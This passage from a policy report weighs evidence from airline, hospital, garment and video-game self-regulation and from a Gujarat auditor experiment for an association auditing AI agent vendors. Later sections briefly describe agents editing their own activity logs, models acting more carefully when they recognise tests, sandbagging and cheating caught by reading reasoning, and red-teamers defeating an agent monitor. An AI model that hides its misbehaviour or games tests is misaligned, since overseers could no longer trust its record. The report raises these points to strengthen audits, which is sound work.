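Another proposed explanation is the cost of making improvements. Safety can improve when senior managers give it more attention, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the annual reports and letting them press their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often means buying new equipment or redesigning a process. Both explanations are plausible but remain conjecture, because the studies did not measure managers' attention or the cost of the improvements.

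The argument about who pays implies that outside certification should make more difference to pollution than to safety, because firms look after safety in their own interest but neglect pollution. Li and colleagues made this case in 2014, relying on the early emissions result, but the published study did not bear that result out. The argument could still hold if the auditors gave too little attention to emissions, but that result no longer supports it.

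Another possibility is that the code reduced the outside pressure that had been keeping pollution down. Once the public and investors worried less about chemical companies, members could put less effort into controlling emissions, while an explosion would still cost them as much as before. This is also conjecture, though the share price results are consistent with it. The inspection results fit less well, because OSHA's inspectors deal with workplace safety, so fewer planned visits should, if anything, have led to more accidents.

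Joining may also have led firms to report their emissions more carefully, so that members' reported pollution rose when their actual pollution did not. More careful reporting would change death counts less. But nobody has shown that joining improved reporting or that better reporting explains the 2013 result.

The simplest explanation is that at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The accident result is more doubtful, and if the true effect on accidents was closer to the matching estimate, or to zero, there is much less to explain. The evidence on pollution is firmer, at least in showing that members did no better than other firms. The code may still have modestly reduced accidents in its early years.

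## What happened in airlines, hospitals, garment factories and video games

Responsible Care went more than a decade without outside audits or expulsions. Private schemes for airlines, hospitals, garment factories and video game shops have relied much more on inspection, and most gave firms something to lose if they failed inspection. Each has produced figures on whether conduct or safety improved, though some are much better evidence than others.

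### Airlines

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) is the trade association for more than 370 airlines, which carry about 85 per cent of the world's air traffic. Its members must pass the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which covers flying, maintenance, cabin crew, cargo and other operations. IATA (2026) counts 916 standards. Originally, at least five auditors spent five days at the airline, which had to fix any breaches before IATA added it to the register. Registration lasts two years.

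The audit was partly a way to save money. In the 1990s, an airline usually inspected another airline before selling seats on its flights, an arrangement known as codesharing, and these inspections overlapped. According to *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, a case study of IATA's safety programmes, IATA estimated that redundant audits cost airlines over $3 billion during the decade. IOSA audits began in 2003, but IATA completed only 39 in 2004 and struggled to persuade its members to sign up. That autumn, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced it would accept the audit when American airlines took on foreign codeshare partners. The case study credits this recognition with much of the programme's later growth.

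In 2006 IATA made the audit a condition of membership, with deadlines at the end of 2006, 2007 and 2008. IATA (2009) reported that ten airlines lost their membership in the process and 11 resigned, a real loss for an association that depends on its members. Most of the ten had failed to arrange or complete an audit, and only one lost its membership for not fixing problems the auditors found. IATA also made compliance easier by helping airlines prepare and paying for members' audits.

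An airline that fails IATA's safety audit can lose business as well as its IATA membership, because codeshare partners look for a passed audit. Of the 449 airlines on the audit register in May 2026, 94 were not IATA members, so registration must have some value apart from membership. The audit reports are confidential, and other airlines and regulators can see one only if the audited airline agrees.

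In its latest annual safety report, IATA (2026) says audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. IATA (2023) also reported a lower rate for audited airlines over the period since 2005, at 1.40 compared with 3.49 for other airlines.

Some of this gap comes from the type of aircraft rather than the audit. Propeller-driven turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025 and jets had 1.03, and IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) says that unaudited airlines fly mainly turboprops. That seems exaggerated, at least for flights, because IATA's totals imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights worldwide and about 8.2 million flights by unaudited airlines, so turboprops made up at most 45 per cent of the latter. Aircraft type doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Among jets alone, IATA's members had 0.70 accidents per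 million flights, roughly a third of the rate of just over two that the totals imply for non-members.

Geography probably matters too. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025 and North Asian airlines had 0.16. An airline with good airports, a competent national regulator and plenty of money will find the audit easier to pass, and would have fewer accidents even without it. IATA's published comparison doesn't adjust for these differences.

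Airlines that pass the audit without joining IATA offer a rough test of its effect. Subtracting members' figures from those for all audited airlines gives these non-members nine accidents in about 1.5 million flights in 2025, and one in a similar number in 2024. The 2025 rate, around six per million, was more than twice that of unaudited airlines. Over both years, audited non-members had three or four accidents per million flights, and unaudited airlines had about 2.5. Ten accidents are too few to show that the audit is useless. But if it were the main reason for IATA members' good record, the accident rate of audited non-members should have been closer to the members' rate.

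Deaths are an even less reliable guide over short periods, because a few crashes can change which group of airlines looks safer. IATA's measure of fatality risk for unaudited airlines was zero in 2024, lower than the figure for its own members. In 2025 it rose to 0.45 per million flights, compared with 0.07 for members.

IATA recently changed how it audits airlines. Its *Risk-Based IOSA* set out a plan to phase out the independent audit firms by the end of 2024 and engage the auditors directly. The new audits concentrate on each airline's main risks. In 2025 they checked fewer standards than conventional audits but found twice as many breaches on average. IATA's *Risk-based IOSA FAQs* (2023) attributes extra findings in the trials to better methods, not necessarily to worse airlines. If so, the older audits missed many breaches, including in the years when IATA cited them as a reason for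 its members' good record.

### Hospitals

American hospitals need to pass an inspection to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. A state agency can carry it out, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor that the federal government has approved. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that the American Hospital Association, the American College of Surgeons and other professional bodies founded in 1951. Its inspectors arrive unannounced. A hospital that lost its accreditation would be embarrassed, but it could keep its Medicare income by passing the state's inspection.

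Lam and colleagues compared the two routes in the BMJ in 2018. Commins reports in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* that they studied 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by the Joint Commission, and 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. The data covered about 4.2 million older patients with one of 15 common medical conditions or six surgical ones.

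According to Healthcare Dive, 10.2 per cent of medical patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 per cent at state-reviewed hospitals. Among surgical patients, 2.4 per cent died in both groups. Crist reports that 22.4 per cent of medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted, compared with 23.2 per cent at state-reviewed hospitals, and that patients rated the state-reviewed hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

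A difference of 0.4 percentage points would mean four fewer deaths for every 1,000 medical patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. But the difference did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Accredited hospitals also had other advantages. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said big, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, and people had expected them to have better results (reported in Advisory Board, 2018).

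The results suggest that private inspection did about as well as government inspection. Every hospital in the study had an inspector of some kind, so the results can't show whether both kinds of inspection prevented many deaths or neither did much. They also don't establish that accreditation is worthless, though some of the coverage made it sound that way.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 published studies, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, nine mixed and four negative. The count gives weak and strong studies the same weight. It also covers many kinds of benefit, while patients might reasonably expect a safety inspection to reduce deaths.

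A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, included 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit from accreditation and five found none. But some of those 15 compared hospitals that followed the accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that did not. Good hospitals probably find the standards easier to follow, so a lower death rate among them doesn't show that accreditation improved their care.

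The choice of accreditor also seems to make little difference. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV, on 24 measures. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons. If hospitals pick the more lenient accreditor, as AI developers might under Frazier's plan, their choice hasn't visibly affected patients, though that could be because neither accreditor has much influence on outcomes.

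The evidence from the inspections themselves is more encouraging. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. About 7.0 per cent of the first group died within 30 days, against 7.2 per cent of the second. Hospitals can't choose the week, so the two groups of patients should be similar. Staff apparently took more care while the inspectors were there and then went back to normal. An inspector who visits an AI agent vendor for a week every year or two might likewise see the vendor at its best.

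### Garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The Western companies that bought clothes from Bangladesh did not own the factories, but they could stop placing orders. According to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*, the companies agreed with the government and international organisations to share responsibility for safety oversight for five years. The companies then formed two schemes.

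The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a legally binding agreement between trade unions and clothing companies, most of them European. Independent engineers inspected each factory for dangers such as overloaded floors and locked exits, and the Accord published their reports under the factory's name. If a factory refused to make repairs, the companies had to stop buying from it. They also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. The unions could take a company to arbitration for breaking these promises, and in 2016 they brought two cases. Both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million.

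According to Columbia Business School's *Improving workplace safety*, North American companies including Walmart and Target formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. It also inspected factories, published repair plans and cut off suppliers that failed to carry them out. But the companies ran it, and no union had signed its agreement or could take a member to arbitration.

By the end of 2018, both schemes reported that their factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards their inspectors had found. This similarity doesn't mean that the Accord's legal force was unnecessary, because the schemes covered different but overlapping groups of factories and each measured its own progress. The Alliance's members might also have done less without the Accord, since they knew that journalists and campaigners would compare them with it. Legal force mattered most when a clothing company failed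 to do its part. The unions could make an Accord company pay towards repairs, while an Alliance company answered only to the other members.

A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence on a narrower question. After the collapse, Bangladesh required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 multinational clothing buyers that had committed to enforce this rule on their suppliers. The experiment covered 84 factories, and the buyers enforced the rule at 41 of them, chosen at random (Boudreau 2020). The random choice means the result can't simply reflect careful factories volunteering for enforcement, as the airline figures might.

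Enforcement significantly increased compliance with the law. VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* reports that this led to a small but statistically significant improvement in indicators of factory safety, which covered physical conditions and safety awareness. There was no sign of a large loss of efficiency. The gains came from better-managed factories. At badly managed ones, neither compliance nor safety improved, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

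The experiment tested buyers' enforcement of one extra rule, not the Alliance as a whole, and 84 factories are too few to show an effect on rare disasters. The finding about management still matters for any scheme that relies on pressure from customers. If a bank refused to buy agents without proper activity logs, a vendor with competent engineers and managers might start keeping them. A vendor that didn't know how might not, and it would need technical help or have to leave the market.

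Both schemes also differed from an ordinary trade association because clothing companies were mostly enforcing safety on their suppliers, who had much less bargaining power. An association of agent vendors would have to enforce safety on the firms that fund it.

### Video games

The American video game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 to give games age ratings. Under ESRB's *Ratings Education and Enforcement Code* (2017), shops that belong to its Retail Council promise not to sell games rated M, for Mature, to anyone under 17 without a parent's permission. A contractor sends mystery shoppers to check. If a shop does badly, the council can give it 30 days to improve and then remove it, which would do little direct harm to a chain like Walmart. Publishers have more to lose. Engadget's *ESRB* (2006) reported that the board could fine them up to $1 million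 for the worst offences or stop rating their games, and most shops would not stock an unrated game.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran its own tests. It sent 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games, and it did the same for other products, including music CDs with a warning label for explicit content. The percentages who succeeded, from FTC (2009) and the two later surveys, were:

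| Survey | M-rated games | Explicit CDs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 83 |
| 2006 | 42 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 47 |

The biggest improvement came between 2003 and 2008. For its 2006 survey, which began in October 2005, the FTC sent shoppers to 406 stores in 43 states. National chains sold games to 35 per cent of the shoppers who visited them, and local and regional shops sold games to 63 per cent. By 2009 seven of the eight major retailers had programmed their tills to prompt the cashier to ask for identification when an M-rated game was scanned. A prompt like this is cheap and works even if the cashier has forgotten the rule.

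The FTC also named the chains. In 2009 it reported that Toys "R" Us had sold games to 44 per cent of its shoppers, a much worse result than its competitors'. In the next survey, the chain sold them in only 10 per cent of 31 attempts. Bad publicity may have prompted the change, but some of it could be chance, since the FTC's shoppers visited each chain only a few dozen times.

Publicity can't be the whole explanation, because the FTC named chains for films and music as well. In 2008 Best Buy sold M-rated games to 20 per cent of the young shoppers but R-rated DVDs to 62 per cent, according to FTC (2008). In 2012 the FTC reported that Target's shops had refused all 37 attempts to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 per cent of the shoppers. Each company had the same staff and customers for both products, so something specific to games must have made the difference. The till prompts and the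 council's own mystery shoppers are likely reasons.

Fear of a law may also have led shops to enforce the ratings. Los Angeles Times' *Survey*, a Reuters story from 2006, reported that many state and federal politicians wanted to ban the sale of violent games to minors and were complaining that shops did not enforce the ratings. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban as a violation of free speech, which removed most of the threat. A year later the rate was still 13 per cent. The threat may have helped start the system, but shops kept using it after the ruling, perhaps because the prompts were already in place and cost almost nothing to keep.

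The industry's later figures are similar. Jay (2019), writing for the ESRB in *UPDATE Fall 2019*, reported that shops enforced their policies 86 per cent of the time. But the ESRB keeps each retailer's score confidential, so parents can't find out which chain enforces its policy least often.

The success was also limited to physical shops. When the FTC checked six retailers' websites in 2009, all six let a customer buy an M-rated game with a gift card, and a child could have bought the card with cash. The ESRB had not rated most mobile games. As sales moved to phones and websites, the good results in shops applied to a smaller share of the games children could buy.

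### How the four schemes compare

| | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who turned away firms that failed? | Who published results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Rarely | Codeshare partners | IATA, as averages; audit reports stay confidential |
| Hospitals | Rarely | Medicare, unless the state approved the hospital | Academic researchers, using patient records |
| Garment factories | Some hazards, but others needed an engineer | Clothing companies | The two schemes, by factory, and Boudreau |
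| Video games | Yes, by sending in a teenager | Shops refused unrated games, but nobody had to refuse a careless shop | The FTC, by chain |

Of the four industries, video games improved most clearly, and their breaches were the easiest to see. The closest match among the norms for AI agents is the approval step in a consumer product, which outsiders can also test. But visibility isn't enough by itself. Alcohol advertisements are at least as easy to check, and producers kept breaking their codes.

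The threat of losing customers or business partners seems to be effective at getting firms to accept inspection. Non-member airlines take IATA's audit even though they have no obligation to the association, and Bangladeshi factories made expensive repairs to keep their orders. Whether inspection then makes anyone safer depends on what it checks and whether the firm can fix the problems. The accident record of audited non-members and the badly managed factories in Boudreau's study are both reasons not to assume that it will.

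The value of publication is harder to judge. Toys "R" Us improved after the FTC named it, but the same publicity had much less effect on DVDs and CDs. Responsible Care's members did not cut their pollution faster than other firms, even though the government published every plant's emissions. INPO, however, may have improved nuclear plants with secret grades. Publication does at least let outsiders see whether a scheme works. Without the FTC's surveys, the only evidence on video games would be the industry's own averages.

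Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these three features, which have eight possible combinations even if each is simply present or absent. The schemes also differ in industry, country and measure of success. They are not a random sample, since a scheme that collapsed early would probably have left no figures to study. Comparisons within a case are better evidence, especially Boudreau's randomly chosen factories and the shops that sold both games and DVDs. These show that private enforcement can change what firms do, at least when the rule is specific and the firm can follow it.

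A government was involved in all four cases, so none of them shows what a private scheme can do without one. The FAA's recognition helped make IATA's audit valuable, and Medicare's money gives hospitals a reason to seek accreditation. The law already required the garment factory committees in Boudreau's experiment, and a federal agency measured how well the video game shops were doing.

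## Can audits of members be trusted?

Outsiders can see few of the ways an agent vendor might break a code, so an association needs auditors inside the firm to catch breaches. In most industries, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose a vendor pays an audit firm $200,000 a year, and the auditor discovers that the vendor skipped its release tests. The auditor could lose the contract by reporting this honestly. A lenient report carries no penalty unless somebody checks the auditor's work, and it may attract other vendors with something to hide. An association could therefore require audits of every member and still learn very little from them.

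### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's pollution over three visits and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution board. The rules were strict. The board certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

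*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the board. The researchers randomly picked about half of the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

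Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants just under the legal limit and 7 per cent above it. The colleges found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, about 44 per cent of the colleges' readings at these plants exceeded the limit, compared with about 16 per cent of the auditors'. At plants under the new system, the figures were 39 and 33 per cent. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors.

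These figures imply that auditors went from reporting roughly a third of the violations to about six in seven. If an association's auditors improved as much, and the association punished every breach they reported, the sanction needed to deter a vendor from a breach worth $2 million to it would fall from nearly $6 million to about $2.3 million.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because the board seldom took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit. The size of the effect is less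 certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison is over time, not randomised. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

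An association that copied the system would fund the pool from members' dues, and if it wanted to reassure the public, it might prefer lenient auditors itself. The researchers, by contrast, raised the money for their pool and had no reason to want good results. Assigning auditors centrally stops a vendor from choosing a lenient one, but it helps only if whoever assigns them wants to hear bad news. An association may not want to. The association for stockbrokers, for example, neglected evidence of price collusion for years.

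### Which factory auditors report more violations

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large audit firm carried out all of them, checking whether suppliers followed their customers' rules on working conditions. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Audits of the same supplier recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the customer did. They recorded 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before, even after the researchers allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

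The number of violations reported also varied with the auditors' backgrounds. Teams reported about one extra violation for every seven additional training courses that their best-trained member had taken. More experienced teams reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. All-female and mixed teams reported 5 to 7 per cent more than all-male ones. Unannounced visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

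Nobody repeated these audits to check how many violations there really were, so the study is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat. The 8 per cent gap is also small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the customer usually decided who would pay for the audit and wanted the results, so a factory could not easily replace a strict auditor. If so, the power to dismiss the auditor may matter more than who pays. For AI agents, a bank that buys a vendor's product could choose the auditor and read the report even if the vendor paid.

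### What an audit of an agent vendor would examine

An auditor checking the five norms for agents would need access to the product, the vendor's records and some of its customers. The vendor could stage a good result in a different way for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor would check | How a vendor could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether each agent can reach only the files, accounts and tools its job needs | Tighten the settings for the audit and loosen them afterwards |
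| Activity logs | Whether every action appears, with its time and the tool used | Delete entries, or hand over a selection |
| Human approvals | Whether someone approved each consequential action, and how long they took to decide | Show a demonstration account where careful staff do the approving |
| Test results | All the results, including failures, and whether the vendor tested the version it sells | Run a test many times and keep the best result |
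| Incident files | Whether complaints, refunds and support requests match the incidents reported | Record an agent's mistake as the customer's, or open no file |

Staging is easiest when the vendor holds the only record. An agent's payments also appear in bank records, and its emails appear in recipients' inboxes. With customers' consent, an auditor could check these outside records for actions missing from the vendor's log. Customers can also show what permissions an agent has in daily use. Test results have no outside record, so an auditor would have to rerun some of the tests, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. Incident files are hard to audit because the auditor is looking for incidents nobody wrote down.

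Auditors must also choose their own samples. If an agent skipped the approval step in 2 per cent of its payments, an auditor who examined 100 payments at random would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the vendor chose the 100 payments, the chance could be zero.

The agent might also tamper with the evidence. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. A log that the agent can edit is poor evidence even if the vendor is honest, so an auditor should check whether the agent has write access to its own log.

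Auditing a vendor is not enough when it rents its model from another company. HubSpot could show an auditor the permissions and approval steps in its Breeze agents, but not how OpenAI had trained and tested the model behind them. The auditor would have to rely on a separate audit of OpenAI, and any weakness in that audit would make the certificates of HubSpot and every other vendor using the same model less reliable.

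### Models that recognise tests, and products that change

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model may do something similar without anyone having planned it. Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented company names or an inbox with only three messages, and a model that has learned to recognise these clues may behave more carefully when they appear. The vendor could then pass the audit without cheating, even though its agent is less careful in real use.

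More realistic tests would help, such as ones that replay real tasks in a copy of a customer's system. An auditor can also compare test results with logs from ordinary use. If an agent paid without approval once in 10,000 test payments but once in 500 real ones, the tests would be a poor guide to its conduct. Another method is to read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI system to review that reasoning (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But this method works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

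Agents also change after the audit. If a vendor updates its product weekly and is audited yearly, the auditor examines about one version in fifty. Even a small change, such as giving an agent one new tool, may let it do things that nobody tested. The supplier of a rented model can also alter it without the vendor doing anything. An association could require vendors to report significant changes, rerun a standard set of tests on every update, and submit to occasional checks between audits.

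Frequent updates would also complicate the kind of repeat checks that worked in Gujarat. A factory changes little in the ten days after an audit, so a large difference between two readings casts doubt on the auditor. Two inspectors who test an agent ten days apart may disagree because the product changed in between. The vendor would need to keep a working copy of the audited version, including its model, instructions, tools and settings, so that a second inspector could tell a bad audit from a changed product.

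### METR's review of Anthropic

In 2026 outside reviewers of leading AI companies mostly studied the dangers of powerful models, and much less often whether a commercial agent asks for approval before making a payment. Their work still shows what access a reviewer can get and who controls the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March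 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

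Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than double. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below double, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR, which had access to the private evidence, thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone reading only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

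METR does not have the financial conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. Donations fund it, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although the company gave it free use of its models. It has also published unfavorable findings. METR (2026) wrote in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey the company cited was too small and too crudely worded to show much.

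But METR needs companies to let it in, which creates its own conflict of interest. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that needing good relations with companies affected its work. It let companies drop out silently, challenged relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and the two organisations' employees have social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges is right that a company can get rid of METR, which the plants in the experiment could not do with their auditors. But the criticism goes too far if it implies that METR's work is useless, since METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic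 and kept its access.

The terms of access also changed during 2026. METR had ten working days to test the Claude Mythos 5.1 model for its September review, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. This arrangement probably lets the team see more, but it makes operational independence harder to claim.

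An audit for an association might look more like the work METR did at OpenAI in the same month. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. A vendor would find it harder to stage a good result when auditors try to break its controls than when they read its documents.

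Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing at all. She argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her point applies much less to a code for agents. An auditor could check thousands of payments and determine, yes or no, whether a payroll agent asked for approval before making each one.

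Audits on this scale also take a lot of labour. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks to answer one main question at one company. Doing the same at thirty vendors every year would take about 18 full-time evaluators. An association could afford to hire that many if it could find enough qualified people. With several hundred vendors, most of the audits would have to be shorter.

### Certificates for agents

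Vendors can already buy a certificate designed for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An AIUC-approved audit firm checks the vendor's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, but the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. Quarterly tests suit a product that changes weekly better than a single annual inspection does, though an agent could still change a dozen times between tests.

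The vendor pays for its own certification, as software companies usually do for the security reports that business customers demand, so AIUC has a reason to keep its customers happy. It also has a reason to be strict, because it sells insurance for agents and certifying a dangerous one could lead to expensive claims. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much AIUC earns from certificates and how much of the insured losses it bears itself. There is no public evidence yet that certified agents cause less harm than others. In the chemical industry, researchers found no measurable improvement in accidents or pollution after outside certification became compulsory.

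SAFA's founders also plan to certify auditors, which could exclude firms that don't understand AI models. Gujarat's experience suggests certification may not achieve much more than that, since the state's pollution board had certified the auditors who were inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues describe a stronger system in American accounting. A 2002 law set up a private, non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them, although the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. To supervise auditors this way, SAFA would need to repeat some of their work and withdraw certification from those who got it wrong.

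### Which audit rules have evidence behind them

The experiment in Gujarat supports having someone other than the vendor assign the auditor, paying auditors a flat fee from a common pool, repeating a random sample of their checks, and paying them for accuracy. It supports these measures only as a package. If an association adopted the common pool but let vendors keep choosing their auditors, the experiment would not support that arrangement, because auditors would still want to be chosen again. Applying even the full package to AI agents assumes that judging whether an agent has more access than it needs is like measuring a chemical in waste water, where two competent people should get nearly the same number.

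Evidence from the factory audits supports rotating auditors and training them better, but it is observational and the effects were small. The evidence for surprise visits is weaker. Hospital patients were slightly less likely to die in weeks when inspectors were present, so people evidently behave differently under inspection, but unannounced factory audits did not find significantly more violations.

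No experiment has tested the AI-specific measures, such as hiding the signs of a test, retesting after each update, keeping copies of old versions or giving evaluators the same access as employees. The case for them rests on reasoning about how agents work and on experience in other fields. An association could test some of them by giving a randomly chosen half of its members the new kind of audit and having a separate team recheck a sample from both halves. An association with hundreds of agent vendors could learn a good deal this way within two years, but one for about a dozen frontier developers would have too few members for the comparison to show much.

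## Can an association punish its own members?

After an auditor reports that a vendor has broken the code, the association has to decide how to respond. Mild sanctions do a vendor little harm, while severe ones can expose the association to lawsuits.

### From a private warning to exclusion from the market

A private warning is the mildest sanction. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the chemical makers' association began telling a board committee in 1996 which members had fallen behind on the Responsible Care code. Board members and staff urged those companies to do more, and some of the companies reportedly resigned from the association under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show the ranking to members but not the public.

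Publishing a violation lets customers respond to it, but it also draws attention to the industry's failures. Nash found that no American trade association yet required members to publish the results of its checks. A fine costs the vendor money directly, but Lenox warns that fines are likely to worry antitrust regulators. An association can also withdraw a vendor's right to display its seal, which matters if customers look for it. Expulsion takes away the other benefits of membership, such as technical help and a say in lobbying. The heaviest sanction is exclusion from the market, which FINRA can impose on a broker because federal law makes membership compulsory.

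The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, was unusually willing to remove members. It suspended several companies that missed the 1992 deadline for their first self-assessment, all of which later complied and rejoined. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside checker, and later nine more for refusing an on-site audit. A company that accepted the audit and did badly had a year to fix the problems and then paid for a second audit. By April 2000, only three of the first 120 or so companies had needed a second audit. The association would not name the companies it expelled, so some of their customers may never have found out.

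All twelve expulsions were for refusing to be checked, not for a bad result. The airline association also removed members mostly over missed audits. Refusing an inspection is easy to prove, and expelling a firm for it saves the association from arguing about how dangerous the firm's conduct was. An association of agent vendors could likewise treat a refusal to hand over activity logs as a serious breach in itself, so that a vendor with something to hide would have to show its logs or leave.

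### Does the threat of expulsion keep poor performers out?

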